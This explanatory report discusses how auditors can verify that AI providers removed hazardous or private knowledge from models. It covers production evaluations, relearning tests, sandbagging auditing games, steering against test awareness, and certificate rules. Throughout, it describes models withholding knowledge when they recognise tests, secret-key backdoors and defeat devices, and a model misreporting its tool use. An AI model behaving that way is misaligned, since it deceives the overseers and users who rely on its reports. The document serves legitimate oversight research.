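Even carefully written audit questions may not resemble what customers send. OpenAI takes its test material from customers instead. Marcus Williams and two colleagues introduced the idea in December 2025 as "production evaluations". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account with results.

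OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations from users who have allowed this and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI uses the share of replies with each fault to forecast how often it will occur after release, and later compares the forecast with real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

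To see whether simulated conversations are hard to recognise as tests, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional test items as tests, whether they were public or private and whether they measured safety or ability. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that, so at most about 14%. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A student's virology homework may therefore look like a test, and a model that withheld knowledge whenever it thought it was being tested would sometimes withhold it from the student.

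For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. One fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model, rather than to the choice of conversations. An auditor who copies real messages but sends them to a stripped-down version of the service could make similar errors.

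Other developers and institutes have begun to measure realism too:

- For coding agents, which use tools as they work, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A model that compared real and simulated sessions took the simulated one for real in 11.6% of cases with a basic imitation. When the imitating model also had the original session, the code and past tool responses to draw on, this rose to 49.5%, practically a coin toss.
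- The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's own staff working with a coding agent to check how realistic its tests were.
- The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compare how often their model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic.
- Ivanov, who writes alignment tests under the name LURE, reports in a forum comment that he made them indistinguishable from real traffic. A forum comment is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's figures.

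All this work concerns how models behave, not what they know. To test knowledge removal this way, an auditor would have to find real conversations that call for the removed knowledge, or add a request for that knowledge to conversations about something else.

### Why hazardous questions stand out

Finding enough real requests is difficult. In GPT-5.4's traffic, OpenAI's graders found content that assisted violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies. If requests for a removed subject were equally common, which is only a guess, the auditor would have to search about 2.3 million replies to find 375 such requests. The auditor might search all of ChatGPT's traffic and find no requests for Anna Berg's address.

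The tester has to write the requests herself, and a question about making a virus more contagious looks like a test wherever she puts it. A conversation about holiday plans that suddenly turns to virus genetics may be even more conspicuous than a quiz.

The AI Security Institute's case study distinguishes between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by its surroundings. Suspicion caused by the task is less of a problem, because a real user's request will also make the model suspicious, so the test still represents ordinary use. If a model withholds virus genetics from anyone who asks directly, it will score low when an auditor asks directly, and that score will be accurate for users who ask the same way. But someone who badly wants the knowledge has reason to disguise the request as coursework or split it into parts that look harmless. The auditor should do the same, because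 otherwise her result will hold only for users who ask directly.

Filters can also make tests easier to recognise. Many services openly refuse dangerous questions, and an auditor can't tell from a refusal what the model knows. If the certificate requires the knowledge to be removed from the model itself, she needs the provider to switch off the filter for her, and the provider then knows which requests are hers.

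Borrowed conversations also contain replies from a model that still had the knowledge, and these replies may include the fact that the auditor is about to ask for. An altered model could copy the fact from the conversation and appear to remember it. The auditor has to discard any conversation that contains the fact, and she can check the rest by giving them to a reference model.

The altered model might also notice that it did not write the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues estimated that using an earlier model's conversations distorted their forecasts by up to about a factor of 2.5. Their models were closely related and all came from the same company, so the effect could be larger for other models. Having a language model rewrite quiz questions as chat messages doesn't avoid the problem, because the messages will share that model's habits of phrasing, which a discriminator can use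 to recognise the test.

Only the provider has the real conversations, and a provider who supplies them for an audit knows what to expect in it. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, using 100,000 conversations for each of three models. Forecasts based on it were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. They were still right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. This is useful to an outside auditor but rough. Because WildChat is public, a model may also have seen it in training.

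### How many questions it takes

Realistic questions take effort to write, so it matters how many the auditor needs. Suppose a model reveals the removed knowledge in 2% of answers under test conditions and in 6% of answers in ordinary use. For two groups of *n* questions each, with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

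The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. With 2% and 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 373, and a slightly more exact version gives 376. So she needs roughly 375 questions in each group, 750 in all. A big difference takes far fewer questions to detect, and about 33 per group are enough to tell a score of 26% from one of 58%.

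These numbers are accurate only if the answers are independent. If the 375 questions cover 25 facts in 15 phrasings each, the answers are correlated, because a model that has kept a fact will tend to reveal it in several phrasings. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same fact, the effective sample size is 375 divided by 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, or about 47 independent questions. Adding facts therefore improves an estimate of the overall rate more than adding phrasings does, although varied phrasings are needed to detect whether the model reacts to the form of a question.

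Testing several cues takes more questions. Five cues, each present or absent, make 32 combinations, and 375 questions for each would total 12,000. An auditor who tests five cues separately at the 5% level will also raise at least one false alarm for about 23% of clean models (1 − 0.95⁵). Lowering the level to 1% for each cue reduces this to about 5% but requires larger groups.

Often the auditor will find no leaks. If 300 questions produce none, the true leak rate is probably below about 1%, because a model that leaked 1% of the time would get through 300 questions without a leak in only 5% of cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This limit applies only to the conditions she sampled, so a test in English doesn't establish the leak rate in Hindi.

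A random sample can miss a rare trigger even within the conditions it covers. Suppose the model reveals the supposedly removed information only when a message contains a certain kind of computer code, which happens in one ordinary prompt in 1,000. A random sample of 300 prompts will contain no such message about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). The auditor needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. If she suspects that code is the trigger, she can include it in a few hundred of her questions. She needs random sampling only for conditions she has not thought of.

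OpenAI's figures show how well a provider can detect rare misbehaviour using its own traffic. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 replies, they would very probably detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of them. They would expect roughly 20 cases at that rate, and they assumed that their audit would recognise a problem that appeared at least ten times. An outside auditor is unlikely to send that many questions. The researchers also point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

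### Defeat devices and secret keys in the field

Rare triggers matter less for a defeat device than one might infer from these figures. The device is useful only if customers can still get at the model's knowledge, so ordinary use has to bring that knowledge out often. In the earlier example with scores of 26% and 58%, a few dozen ordinary questions would reveal the difference. Similarly, the West Virginia researchers detected the pollution from Volkswagen's cars by driving them, and did not need to know how the software worked.

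A provider could make the device harder to find by making the model reveal its knowledge less often, but the model would then be less useful to customers. At a leak rate of 6% in ordinary use, an auditor needs hundreds of questions instead of dozens, but the provider has lost most of what it wanted to keep.

A secret key avoids this trade-off, because only the key's owner has to be able to reach the knowledge. If the key is a random string of 20 letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and no sample of real traffic will contain the right one unless the owner happens to use it. The auditor's chances of finding it stay practically at zero even if she asks more questions, in more languages and from more accounts. To bring out the knowledge without the key, she needs access to the model itself.

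## Tests that inspect or retrain the model

An auditor who has a copy of the model can train it further to see what knowledge comes back, and can read or change the internal signals it computes while answering. Customers of a chat service cannot do either. These methods might reveal knowledge hidden behind a secret key without anyone having to guess the key. They also address the more basic problem that a model can still hold knowledge in its weights while giving the same answers as a model that never had it.

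### Same answers, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with an experiment they call oracle matching, where the oracle is a reference model. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone, so that it never learned Korean. To remove the Korean from the bilingual model, they trained it to reproduce the reference model's token probabilities on both English and Korean text until the difference between the two models' probabilities was close to zero.

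They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the reference model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. They found the same with a model that was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A third model started with random weights and also learned to reproduce the reference model's outputs. It then learned Korean at about the same speed as the reference model. Copying a model that does not know Korean does not in itself make Korean easier to learn, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what its old weights still contained.

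These models had only 100 million weights, and removing a whole language is different from removing a set of facts, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on either point. If two models can give almost identical answers and still differ in what a little training brings out, no set of questions can establish that knowledge has been removed from the weights. The bilingual model, like other models with uniform suppression, had no defeat device, but a certificate of removal would still have been false.

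Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested a similar point with invented facts. In each of 45 experiments on nine small language models, they took a model whose knowledge was suppressed but intact and ran checks that used only its outputs. The model passed every check in 12 of the 45 experiments. They conclude that catching such a model requires either a relearning test or access to its internals.

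The third model in the oracle-matching experiment also suggests how an honest provider could remove knowledge properly and do well on a relearning test. The provider first suppresses the knowledge by an ordinary method, then trains a fresh model to copy the suppressed one. The copy inherits the behaviour without the old weights. Lee and colleagues found a variant that takes less computing power and only partly overwrites the old weights. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing power. With Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, it slowed the relearning of WMDP material but lowered performance on general knowledge by about 5%.

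### Training on some facts and testing on others

The simplest relearning test trains the model on the removed facts and measures how quickly it relearns them. The result is hard to interpret because a model that never knew the facts would learn them too, and there is no agreed speed that separates remembering from learning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem by dividing the removed facts into two groups, *T* and *V*, chosen so that knowing *T* does not help the model guess *V*. They then train the model on *T* and test it on *V*.

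Suppose a provider says it has removed the dates of 785 historical events from a model. The auditor trains the model on 628 of the dates (*T*) and asks about the remaining 157 (*V*). The model can't infer the year of a treaty from the year an unrelated organisation was founded, so if it now gets most of *V* right, those dates must have been in its weights all along. The training helps because the provider used the same method on both groups, so undoing the suppression of *T* tends to undo the suppression of *V*.

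Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model and *U*(θ) the weights after the removal. The removal is complete if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after a complete removal should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use the score on *V* as an estimate. A high score means that the information is there. A score near chance makes it likely that the information is gone, but doesn't prove it.

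They tried three removal methods on Llama 3 8B: reversed training combined with a retain set, RMU (which scrambles internal signals on forget-set topics), and training on wrong answers. The removal used plain text, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. The facts came from a list of dated events, from MMLU and from WMDP, which they first had to filter because some of its questions overlapped and others tested skills. They measured the result as a recovery rate:

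recovery rate = (altered model's score on *V* after retraining) / (original model's score on *V* after the same retraining)

For every method, the recovery rate was above 88% when the removal had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This rate includes points earned by guessing. If the original model scored 60% and guessing alone would earn 25%, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean that the altered model scored 53%, and so recovered (53 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 80%, of the original model's accuracy above chance.

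Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates. Severe damage to a model therefore does not show that the target knowledge is gone.

The exception was a fourth set of facts, made up of invented names and years of birth, which the model learned in a short round of extra training before they were removed. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never been taught these facts reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods came close to truly removing them, assuming the original model scored near 100%. Facts that a model learns late in training may be easier to remove than those it learned at the start. This is only a suspicion, based on one such dataset, but it matters for benchmarks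 like TOFU, whose invented authors are also added late. A method that passes TOFU may still fail to remove knowledge learned earlier, such as virology.

Deeb and Roger also tried to defeat their own test with a model that gave some people's birthdays and hid others, so retraining could not succeed just by undoing a general tendency to withhold answers. Retraining raised the model's score on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also worked on a model that other researchers had made resistant to further training, but only after a wide search over learning rates. The test might still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different part of a model's weights, because restoring one fact would not help restore the others.

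A greater limitation is that the auditor needs many independent facts. If a provider has removed the addresses of a hundred people, she can train the model on ninety and ask it about the other ten. If only Anna Berg asked for removal, there are no other addresses to use as *T*. The auditor also cannot split an ability such as programming into independent parts, because training on one half improves the other.

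### When the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests break the rule that the training must not help the model answer the test questions. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, then tested it on questions they had held back. The training should not have helped, because Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and the held-back questions were about different people, but the score still rose significantly. The fictional biographies apparently share patterns that make the answers easier to guess. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

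Some recoveries are too large for this explanation. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after RMU, down from 64.4% before it. Training the model on five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples of other material can't have taught it the answers to more than a thousand biology questions.

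Prompts can carry information too. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens which, placed before every question, raises an unlearned model's score on the same biology questions to about 55%. Specifying that share of the right answers to 1,300 four-option questions takes about

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. The string could in principle contain the answers. To show that this can happen, the researchers searched for a string with a copy of a small model that had memorised the quiz. It then raised the score of the ordinary version from 39.9% to 53.8%.

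The calculation shows only what a string could hold, and the search in the demonstration could draw on a model full of answers. The original attack used fewer than ten questions, but it also consulted the pre-removal model. Some of the information may have come from that model, so an auditor who uses this method can't be sure which model supplied the knowledge.

The results of these tests also depend on the form of the question. With the same string, the model scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four letters, but 26.3% when it wrote out its answers. Retraining restored the letter scores of models treated with NPO, but not their scores when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when it used the same format as the removal. An auditor who retrains and tests only with four-option questions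 could overstate what a customer would get from the model, or miss knowledge that retraining in another format would have restored.

Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluation should put as little new information into the model as possible and should cover the ways people will use the model, including free writing. They recommend that evaluators declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may supply, and report leaks separately for each format. They would also add tests of memorisation. If a very short prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage from the forget set, the removal has failed, but the absence of such a prompt does not show that the removal succeeded.

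An auditor can manage this objection with a control, giving a reference model the same training and subtracting its gain from the altered model's, as with the excess gap between a quiz and ordinary questions. Deeb and Roger used this kind of control to get their 31.2% figure for the birthdays.

Where no reference model exists, an auditor can compare the altered model's ignorance of the removed facts with its ignorance of newly invented facts, which no model has learned. Yang and Yeung used such facts in one of their output checks. The check needs enough invented facts to make a chance result unlikely. With four removed and four invented facts, there are 70 ways to pick which four of the eight are the removed ones, so a perfect separation would arise by luck one time in 70. That is too often for an auditor who is comparing 20 versions of a model and wants at most a 5% risk of error overall,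 which requires a risk of at most 1 in 400 for each version. With four invented facts, the check could not reject any of 820 altered models, but with 16 it rejected 498.

The invented facts must also be as hard to guess as the removed ones. On TOFU they were much harder to guess, because even the true reference model could infer some of the forget set from the style of the rest of the dataset. The check therefore rejected every altered model, and would have done so no matter how well the removal had worked.

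Pass marks that an auditor fixes in advance are risky for the same reason. Yang and Yeung first set absolute limits on lost knowledge and on how far a model could be from the original after relearning the facts. The reference model met all the requirements in only 1 of the 45 experiments. In 31 of them, even the original model drifted past the relearning limit after the same training. A sensible limit has to start from a reference model's results under identical conditions and allow for variation between retrainings.

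### The auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined how well auditors do without that knowledge. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, three honest and two that deliberately scored below their ability on at least one task. The other team had to work out which were which, and could compare them with a weaker model they knew to be honest.

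In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use deception probes. They correctly classified one of the five models. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for release was sandbagging. Changing the prompt misled them most, because it often improved the performance of honest models as much as that of sandbagging ones. One honest model behaved just like the comparison model, but they still put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%.

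In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They now got two of the five right, slightly below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

The auditors trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single example of a stronger model solving a task, then measured its score on the whole task. One correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, though for one of them the researchers showed this only after the game because the auditors had run out of time. Training on a different task did not reliably help, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on the sandbagging.

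But the demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. One gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science quiz, and the comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always replied the same way and they could repeat the moves in the example. The size of a gain was also an unreliable measure of how much a model had been hiding. One sandbagging model improved by 35 points on a task where it had been hiding only about 13.

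An auditor of knowledge removal has an easier job in this respect than Taylor and colleagues' auditors, who had to decide whether a model was holding back. For them, an honest model that improved was a false alarm. The removal auditor only has to decide whether the knowledge is still there. Training a model on a correct answer about one virus can't teach it the facts about hundreds of others. If that training raises its score on a virology quiz from 26% to 58%, the model should fail certification, whether it was sandbagging or the removal training had merely disturbed its use of the letters A to D. The auditor still has to rule out the possibility that the model learned to guess better from the wording of the options, in which case a reference model would show the same gain.

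The result is encouraging, but five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained by researchers to underperform may be easier to restore than a model that chose to underperform for its own reasons. They advise developers to include this kind of training in tests of ability without waiting to find out whether a model is sandbagging. They mention that shallow unlearning could cause sandbagging by accident, so the advice also applies to removal tests.

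### Comparing internal signals before and after

Retraining takes time and requires permission to change the weights. Another approach compares the model's internal signals before and after the claimed removal, without retraining it. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) gives a strong reason to inspect these signals. In about 97% of its trials, deceptive submissions got past verifiers that rely on outputs.

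Their own verifier works on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class such as "ship" or "frog". Suppose a provider claims to have removed the influence of 100 photographs. The auditor chooses another 100 that stayed in the training data, matched by class, and runs all 200 through both the original model and the altered one. For each photograph she calculates four measures of change:

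- Activation route shift: how much the set of strongly responding units in the network has changed.
- Representation shift: how far the list of numbers that represents the photograph has turned in direction, measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old list and the new one.
- Neighbourhood persistence gap: how many of the photograph's nearest neighbours, among a fixed set of reference pictures, are no longer the same. If three of its ten nearest neighbours survive, the two groups share 3 of 17 different pictures, and the gap is 1 − 3/17, or about 0.82.
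- Manifold rank drop: how much less closely the photograph now sits among pictures of its own class, relative to how closely other pictures sit among theirs.

Any update to a model somewhat shifts its signals for every picture. The auditor therefore subtracts the average of each measure over the 100 retained pictures from its average over the 100 removed ones. Without this subtraction, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% when the provider was removing a whole class, and from 95.7% to 77.4% when it was removing individual pictures.

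She still has to know whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. She mixes the 200 photographs, labels 100 of them "removed" at random and calculates the four differences again, and she repeats this many times. The shuffled results show how large a difference arises when the labels mean nothing. She then expresses each real difference on that scale:

*Z* = (real difference − average shuffled difference) / standard deviation of the shuffled differences

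The verifier uses the second largest of the four *Z* values. If they are 4.1, 3.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 3.2. The auditor calculates the same score for every shuffle and accepts the removal if the real score exceeds, for example, 95% of the shuffled ones. With four independent measures, the 95% limit would be about 1.3, so this removal would pass. Using the second largest value requires at least two measures to agree, but they can be any two. Zhou and colleagues also tried the largest, the smallest and the average, and all were less accurate.

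On three image collections, the verifier accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of a whole class and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual pictures. It rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the deceptive submissions, though these had been designed to fool tests of outputs, not this one. It also often accepted incomplete removals. When the provider carried out only three quarters of a request, the verifier accepted 84% of class removals and 65% of individual picture removals.

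Nobody has shown that the method works on language models, where a fact is not tied to a single input as a photograph is. The method also needs the original model, which the provider must supply and could misrepresent. Finally, it assumes that the software running the models reports their internal signals accurately. A provider willing to falsify other evidence might falsify these signals too, unless the auditor runs both models on her own computers.

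A more fundamental concern is that the verifier measures whether the signals have changed, which does not establish that the knowledge is gone. RMU scrambles signals mostly on the forget set, which is the pattern the verifier looks for. A verifier of this type might well accept RMU models, even though Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge from them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends a stricter test of whether the altered model's internal signals resemble those of a model retrained without the forget set. This would fit the definition of removal better, but auditors of hazardous knowledge usually lack such a retrained model.

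### Turning down the signal of a test

A relearning test can show that the knowledge is still in the weights, but not why the model failed the quiz. Steering might. To steer a model, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal signals while it is answering. The list can be the direction that a linear probe uses to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Let *a* be the signal at one layer, *m* its typical length, and *ŵ* the direction from "ordinary" to "test", scaled to length 1. The auditor replaces *a* with

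*a*′ = *a* − α*mŵ*

A positive α lowers the internal signal of being tested, and a negative α raises it.

If a model withholds its knowledge because it recognises the quiz, lowering the recognition signal should bring the knowledge back. Suppose the model's score then rises from 26% to 58% while a reference model stays at 27%. That would suggest the model had scored low because it recognised the quiz. If the provider's removal method had erased the facts, the score would stay at 26%.

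Forgetting that depends on a question's format is the difficult case. Devbunova found that a probe meant to detect tests may instead detect rigid templates. Steering along such a direction could make the model treat a four-option question as a casual one, and so restore knowledge that it had lost only in the four-option format. The auditor would then wrongly attribute the forgetting to test recognition rather than format. She needs a direction that stays the same when tests and ordinary requests swap formats.

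Evidence that steering works as intended is mixed. Heidari and colleagues steered four open models along the direction of their probe, built with prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). Steering towards "test" made the models mention tests more often. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating of voiced awareness rose by up to 0.7 in the Olmo model with 7 billion weights, but only by 0.2 in the 32-billion-weight version. An auditor would want to steer the other way, but this did not consistently reduce such remarks, because the models hardly made any to begin with. At high strengths, steering broke some models. Qwen3 32B returned empty answers, which in a quiz would look the same as knowing nothing about the subject.

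Other work has measured behaviour instead of remarks. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering significantly changed how safely reasoning models behaved, and that the effect differed between models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. Both cases involved safety tests, but the closest experiment on withheld ability is reported in a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, whose title gives its conclusion: *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*. If that holds more widely, a sandbagging model could still score low under steering, and an auditor could not treat an unchanged score as proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

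A rise in the score is not conclusive either, since any push to a model's internal signals can change its behaviour. Researchers usually compare the effect with the effect of a random direction of the same length. *SteerCheck* (2026) argues that this control is too weak, and recommends comparing interventions that disturb the model's outputs by the same amount. The UK AI Security Institute apparently ran into this problem when it steered GLM-5, an open model, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. According to an AI-generated news summary by Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, directions taken from irrelevant contrasts, such as where a book was placed, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the direction for test awareness did. The source is weak, but the finding agrees with the earlier experiment on QwQ-32B, in which suppressing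 awareness also weakened refusal directly.

A knowledge quiz is a better setting for steering than a blackmail scenario, because a random disturbance can easily change how inclined a model is to blackmail someone but is unlikely to produce hundreds of correct answers about viruses. If steering along several irrelevant directions leaves the score at 26% and steering along the one for test awareness raises it to 58%, random disturbance is a poor explanation for the rise, though it could explain a rise of three or four points.

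### What each test can catch

These tests all examine the copy of the model that the provider hands over, so none of them would reveal that customers are using a different one.

| Test | Access the auditor needs | Origin of failure it catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on some removed facts, testing on others | Permission to train the model, and many independent facts | Any of the three, if the knowledge is in the weights, but without showing which | Facts that help in guessing one another; practice with the question format |
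| Training on one correct demonstration | Permission to train the model, and one good answer | Withholding by the model, or a device built into its weights; probably also format-dependent forgetting | Honest models that learn the task or the format from the example |
| Comparing internal signals before and after | The original and altered models, their internal signals, and the forget and retain sets | A provider who changed the answers without changing the model's internal signals | About 1% of genuine class removals and 5% of single-picture removals, in image classifiers |
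| Lowering the internal signal of a test | The ability to read and change internal signals | Withholding by a model that recognises the test | Format-dependent forgetting that looks like withholding; side effects of the steering |

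## Rules that tie the certificate to the deployed system

An auditor can ask excellent questions and still certify a model that no customer uses, and the provider can change its service the day after certification. Better tests would prevent neither problem, so a certification scheme also needs rules about what the provider sells, what it discloses and what it is held responsible for afterwards. Emissions law offers precedents for several such rules, though each has a weakness when applied to AI.

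### Matching the tested copy to the sold copy

The American ban on defeat devices applies to every new car, not only the one tested in the laboratory. Muncrief and colleagues note that the EPA can also demand detailed calibration data for all emission-related components, against which it can compare a car that has been sold.

For an AI model the comparison can be exact, because a model is a file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, and in practice two different files never give the same string. If the auditor publishes the fingerprint of the model she tested, anyone who downloads the weights can check whether they have the same model. A published fingerprint would have immediately shown that the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick were different.

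Customers of a closed service never receive the file, but they could get similar assurance from attested hardware, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes. The processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the computer's operating system cannot read it. It calculates a hash of the code and settings loaded there, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Whoever requests the report sends a random number that it must include, so the provider can't present an old report.

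*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using this hardware to test AI models. The provider would load its weights without revealing them to the auditor, and the auditor would load her questions without the provider being able to collect them. The hardware would run the test and sign a result that includes the fingerprint of the weights. Customers would later receive signed confirmation that the audited model produced their answers.

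A matching fingerprint proves only that two models are the same. Volkswagen could have put identical software in its test cars and its customers' cars, and the fingerprints would have matched. This rule stops a provider from switching models but does not address a defeat device inside the certified weights, whether someone built it or training produced it.

The fingerprint also covers only what the provider loads into the protected memory. A commercial service includes standing instructions, filters, search tools and software that decides which model answers each request. If that software sends virology questions to the old model, the answers will lack a valid confirmation, but customers will notice only if they check every answer. A search tool could look up facts the model has really lost. The certificate therefore has to state whether it covers the model alone or the whole service.

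#### Comparing answers from outside

An auditor can compare the service's answers with those of the certified model without the provider's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. Each model picks certain numbers more often than others, for example, which helps to identify it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) sent five prompts 50 times each to services running 16 different models. These 250 requests clearly separated services running the model they claimed from those that had substituted another, even one from the same family.

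Honest services also differ from one another. An earlier audit, cited in *One Token Is Enough*, found that a third of the tested services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights, but this doesn't prove that they were cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own settings for randomness, standing instructions and software, usually without documenting them, and that a simple comparison can't distinguish these choices from substitution.

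*API-TAIL* also identifies partial substitution as the hard case. If a service uses a different model for 2% of its answers, 250 requests will return only about five answers from that model. A provider faking knowledge removal could send only questions about the removed subject to the old model. Every request for a random number would then reach the certified model, and the comparison would show nothing wrong. The auditor would have to ask about the removed subject from accounts the provider can't recognise, which amounts to repeating the removal test on the live service.

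#### Updates

A product can also change after an honest test. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update, according to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025). HP had programmed the change to take effect months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

Any update to a model's weights changes its fingerprint. If every update voided the certificate, providers might put off useful repairs, but if no update did, the certificate would soon describe a model that no longer exists. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, requires signatories to repeat their risk assessment before they release a deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier assessment. Such changes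 may include further training, new tools and a new way of building the model into products.

The provider judges which changes are material, and this rule is too lenient for knowledge removal. In the experiment that Feng and colleagues cite, training on five unrelated examples restored nearly all of a model's lost score on hazardous biology. A routine update could do the same by accident, so any further training should require a new test.

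### Listing everything that changes behaviour

American carmakers must list and justify every device that adjusts the emission controls. The list makes enforcement easier because an undeclared device is a violation, whatever its purpose. Volkswagen's representatives told British MPs that in the United States any engine setting that departed from the basic one without being announced "could be considered a defeat device". In 2016 the maximum civil penalty was $37,500 per vehicle.

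An AI provider's list could include standing instructions, filters, rules for choosing between models, and settings that apply only to certain accounts. For each one, the provider would state what it responds to, what it changes and why. The company whose new virology filter happened to reach the auditor's account before other customers' could have declared the staged release in advance, and she could then have waited until everyone had the filter. The list should also include the forms of question the provider used to train and select the model, and the number of versions it tested.

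The EU code already covers some of this. A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report containing the model's standing instructions, the topics it should refuse, the versions on offer, and all safety measures and their limitations. On request, the company must also explain how the software components around the model fit together. These disclosures would help an investigator find a filter or a second model, but the company doesn't have to list every condition that changes the model's behaviour.

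No provider could write a complete list of that kind for a neural network. An "element of design" in a car is a separate part or piece of code, whereas a network has billions of weights that respond to every feature of the input. The provider may not know that the model fails only on four-option questions. A duty to declare components therefore covers parts that people installed but not behavior that training produced.

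A provider can still measure the effects of triggers it can't list. Ferrara recommends that every published benchmark result come with an analysis of how much the model's behaviour changes with each type of trigger. Under such a rule, a provider that reported a score of 26% on a virology quiz would also have to report the model's score on the same questions asked in conversation, so it could no longer claim that it hadn't noticed the difference.

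### Checking after release

The EPA tests cars after certifying them, and European governments can withdraw a car model's approval or order a recall. For AI, the auditor would keep testing the live service through ordinary accounts, and the certificate would lapse if the results no longer supported it.

If each test has a 5% chance of failing a sound model, monthly testing would wrongly fail 46% of sound models at least once in a year. The certifier should therefore confirm a failed test with new questions before withdrawing a certificate.

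Under the EU code, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The company may not retaliate against them, may not train on their tests without permission, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. But the company selects the evaluators, so it knows who they are. Their access therefore helps them inspect a model but is much less useful for finding out whether the service treats auditors differently.

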